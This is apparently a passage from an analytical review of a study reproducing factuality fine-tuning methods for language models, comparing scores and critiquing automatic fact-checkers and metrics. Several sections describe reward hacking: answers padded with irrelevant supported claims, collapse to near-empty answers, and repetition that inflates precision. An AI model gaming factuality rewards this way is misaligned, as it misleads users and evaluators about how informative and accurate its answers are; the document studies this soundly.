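All five methods produced fewer supported claims per biography than the base model. On Alpaca Fact, only KnowRL produced more than the base model. Two scores were significantly better than the base model's: FAITH's filtered precision and FactGRPO's filtered F1@K, both on biographies.

FAITH's gain comes from answers that contain almost no information. The average biography shrank from 274 words to three, and many answers made no checkable claim. Those answers count as zero precision, and excluding them would raise FAITH's precision on Alpaca Fact from 10.1% to 78.1%. The problem is clear from F1@K because it also measures recall.

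Whether this was a fair test of FAITH is debatable. Amatya and colleagues argue that its developers present it as a general method for factuality. But Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers to factual questions, and all their test sets consist of such questions. The biographies show that FAITH's training destroys a model's ability to write long answers, which matters to anyone who would use it in a chatbot. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA are fairer tests, and FAITH did badly on them too.

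FactGRPO improved F1@K by 0.017, but the difference is no longer significant if $K$ for biographies rises from 20 to 23. Reinforcement learning probably didn't produce the gain, because before filtering, F1@K rose from 0.370 for the base model to 0.394 after SFT, then fell to 0.383 by the end of training.

The unfiltered scores also show that F1@K can rise without an increase in accuracy or detail. FactGRPO had a higher average F1@K than the base model, although its average precision and recall were both slightly lower. This happened because F1@K is calculated separately for each answer and penalises answers with high precision and low recall, or the reverse. FactGRPO seems to have written fewer such answers.

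### Which stage of training changed the answers

Four of the methods begin with supervised fine-tuning, and Amatya and colleagues tested the models again after that stage. In the table, "final" means after preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

| Method | TruthfulQA correct: after SFT | TruthfulQA correct: final | Biography precision: after SFT | Biography precision: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
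| FLAME | 43.1% | 42.4% | 33.4% | 33.8% |
| KnowRL | 40.1% | 40.3% | 27.0% | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 23.6% | 23.1% | 35.3% | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 16.5% | 17.0% | 37.3% | 37.4% |

The base model scored 41.6% on TruthfulQA and 35.1% on biography precision. SFT caused the large drops on TruthfulQA, and the second stage did not reverse them. FAITH's biographies were already three words long after SFT, because its training targets were short answers such as names and dates.

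Amatya and colleagues conclude that it matters little whether training is on-policy or offline, but their evidence is weak. The methods also differ in their data, rewards and amount of training, and the second stage barely changes any of the models, so comparing two kinds of second stage cannot show much. Chen and colleagues compared DPO and GRPO more directly, on the same model and prompts after the same SFT stage, and found that GRPO gave more correct facts and a higher win rate.

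The FactGRPO reproduction also did not match the original study's SFT results. In the original study, SFT alone raised precision from 25.9% to 36.5% on biographies and from 60.2% to 70.1% on Alpaca Fact. Amatya and colleagues used the same released SFT data, but precision stayed within 0.2 points of the base model on both. The shorter reinforcement learning cannot explain this, because SFT comes first, so something else in the training or testing must differ.

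The prompt may have affected the test results. FactGRPO trains the model to write its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. The model always followed this format in training, but in the tests, where it received only the question, it did so in 83% of biographies, 60% of Alpaca Fact answers and under 1% of TruthfulQA answers. Much of the test may therefore have measured the model outside the conditions in which it had learned to reason.

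Amatya and colleagues then scored every model's answers with every method's reward. The comparison leaves out FAITH's one-word answers. A model trained with a reward should at least score better on it than the base model does, but two of the other four did not:

- FLAME's reward rated the base model's answers above those of the FLAME model.
- KnowRL's reward rated the KnowRL model about the same as the base model, and the FLAME model higher than both.
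- FactAlign's reward slightly preferred the FactAlign model.
- FactGRPO's reward strongly preferred the FactGRPO model, but only because every other model's answers failed its format check and scored −1.

Amatya and colleagues take this as evidence that the rewards measure format, length or brevity more than factuality. A simpler reading of the FLAME and KnowRL results is that training did not raise the reward. If so, those results provide little evidence about the effect of raising it.

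### Irrelevant and repeated claims

Rewards that count supported claims can give high scores to answers that say little about their subject. In the first FactGRPO run, the model was asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez and said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. The factuality part of the reward gave this answer 0.93. Another answer explained the origin of a person's first name and surname instead of describing the person, and scored 0.75.

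*Core* (2024) had already described a more extreme version of the problem, in which a model can get perfect precision for a biography of Joe Biden by repeating ten times that he is a human. It recommends counting only informative claims, and counting each one once. VeriScore does neither. In one answer, it twice counted the statement that a woman was a community leader, because the extracted claims differed by one letter. In another, it counted bare song titles as supported claims.

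Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on Alpaca Fact for every model that wrote long answers. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained irrelevant but supported claims, which Amatya and colleagues present as a sign of reward hacking. But that was the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers, and the highest was 46%. On Alpaca Fact, however, the filter lowered FactGRPO's precision the most. The reward allows filler, but these figures don't show that training on it produced more.

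### How the choice of measure changes the scores

Other choices in the evaluation often changed the scores more than any of the methods did. Even when VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it extracted the same list of claims both times for fewer than half of them.

The choice of $K$ is a particular problem when it depends on which models are being compared. Amatya and colleagues calculated $K$ as the median number of claims for several groups of models. For biographies, $K$ was 5 for a group with five versions of FAITH, because those versions wrote so little, and 29 for a single model scored alone. The base model's F1@K on the same answers was 0.442 with a $K$ of 5 and 0.331 with a $K$ of 29. Chen and colleagues call $K$ "semi-arbitrary" and avoid the problem by reporting the number of supported claims instead.

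The source of evidence mattered even more. Checking each biography against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points, from 35.1% to 14.0% for the base model. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. FLAME and FactGRPO ranked below the base model when checked against the web but above it when checked against Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's advantage was statistically significant.

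For short answers, changing the judge affected the scores but not the main conclusion. When gpt-oss-120b, an open model, replaced GPT-4o as the judge, up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA changed. The base model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%, but FactGRPO and FAITH still did far worse than the others.

To see how accurate the automatic labels were, two of the researchers independently checked 300 claims, 50 from each model. They did not see VeriScore's verdicts. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not really claims. They agreed with each other on whether the web evidence supported a claim in 78% of cases. Where they agreed, VeriScore gave the same verdict 84% of the time, but its errors were lopsided:

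| Automatic label | Share that both researchers confirmed, where they agreed |
|---|---|
| Supported | 97% |
| Unsupported | 65% |
| Relevant | 99% |
| Irrelevant | 55% |

VeriScore rarely accepts an unsupported claim but often rejects a supported one, so true precision is probably higher than the reported figures. The relevance filter also removes many relevant claims, so the answers probably contain less filler than it suggests.

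These errors could also make a real improvement look smaller. If the rates in the table applied to all of the base model's biography claims, about 17 of its 27.6 claims would be supported, not the 12 that VeriScore counted. VeriScore would accept about 68% of the supported claims and 3% of the others, so a true 10-point rise in precision would appear as a rise of about 6.5 points. This estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of each kind of label and left out claims on which the researchers disagreed. But it suggests that VeriScore would still detect a large gain, while understating its size.

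Some disagreement among expert fact-checkers is unavoidable. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked claims in AI-written news scored only 0.39 for agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One claim was that "most states" openly criticise the structure of the UN Security Council, and experts can reasonably differ on how much evidence that requires.

Similar problems affect other automatic checkers. Godbole and Jia, in *Verify with Caution*, tested five of them on 11 datasets and found that they were inconsistent with one another, often misjudged how accurate a system was, and were biased against heavily paraphrased text. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* found that checkers for summaries all did substantially worse on cases that need more than a comparison of surface features. A method that changes a model's style could therefore raise or lower the model's score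 without changing its accuracy.

### How much the failed reproductions prove

The shared tests were sensitive enough to detect a difference of 0.017 in F1@K, so they would easily have detected gains as large as the published ones. The methods therefore did not produce gains of that size in this set-up. A developer who follows these papers with one small chat model, adapters and a modest budget should not expect a clear improvement in factuality.

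These results are weaker evidence about how the methods perform when fully trained. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs, and they gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its intended training. Adapters may also learn less than full fine-tuning, and larger models may respond differently.

FLAME was at a different disadvantage on the shared model, Llama-3.1 8B. The method is meant to train a model on its own answers to factual questions, but Amatya and colleagues trained this one on answers from Llama-2 70B, which they reused from their reproduction of FLAME on that larger model. That reproduction is better evidence about FLAME, and in it the method improved accuracy on two of the three sets of prompts.

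Gains in knowledge are also hard to detect on SimpleQA, since the base model answers only 3.4% of its questions correctly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on factual questions substantially improved recall on new questions. But this training needs questions that the model sometimes gets right, because otherwise the model almost never earns a reward to learn from. The paper gives SimpleQA as an example of a question set that is too hard for this.

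Most other comparisons come from the developers of rival methods, who have less reason to tune a competitor carefully. Dong and colleagues tested two earlier approaches on short questions: InFact, and DPO on factuality pairs built as Lin and colleagues describe. The table shows Dong and colleagues' measure of precision, averaged over three question sets.

| Training | Llama-3 8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
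| Ordinary SFT | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| DPO on factuality pairs | 64.3% | 63.2% |
| InFact | 71.3% | 68.6% |
| FAITH | 74.3% | 72.2% |

InFact's gain held up on both models in another team's tests, while DPO helped only one of them. For long answers, FactTune has also had mixed results outside its original study. It reduced errors in generated biographies in Gu and colleagues' tests, but its confidence-based version increased them in Zhang and colleagues' tests.
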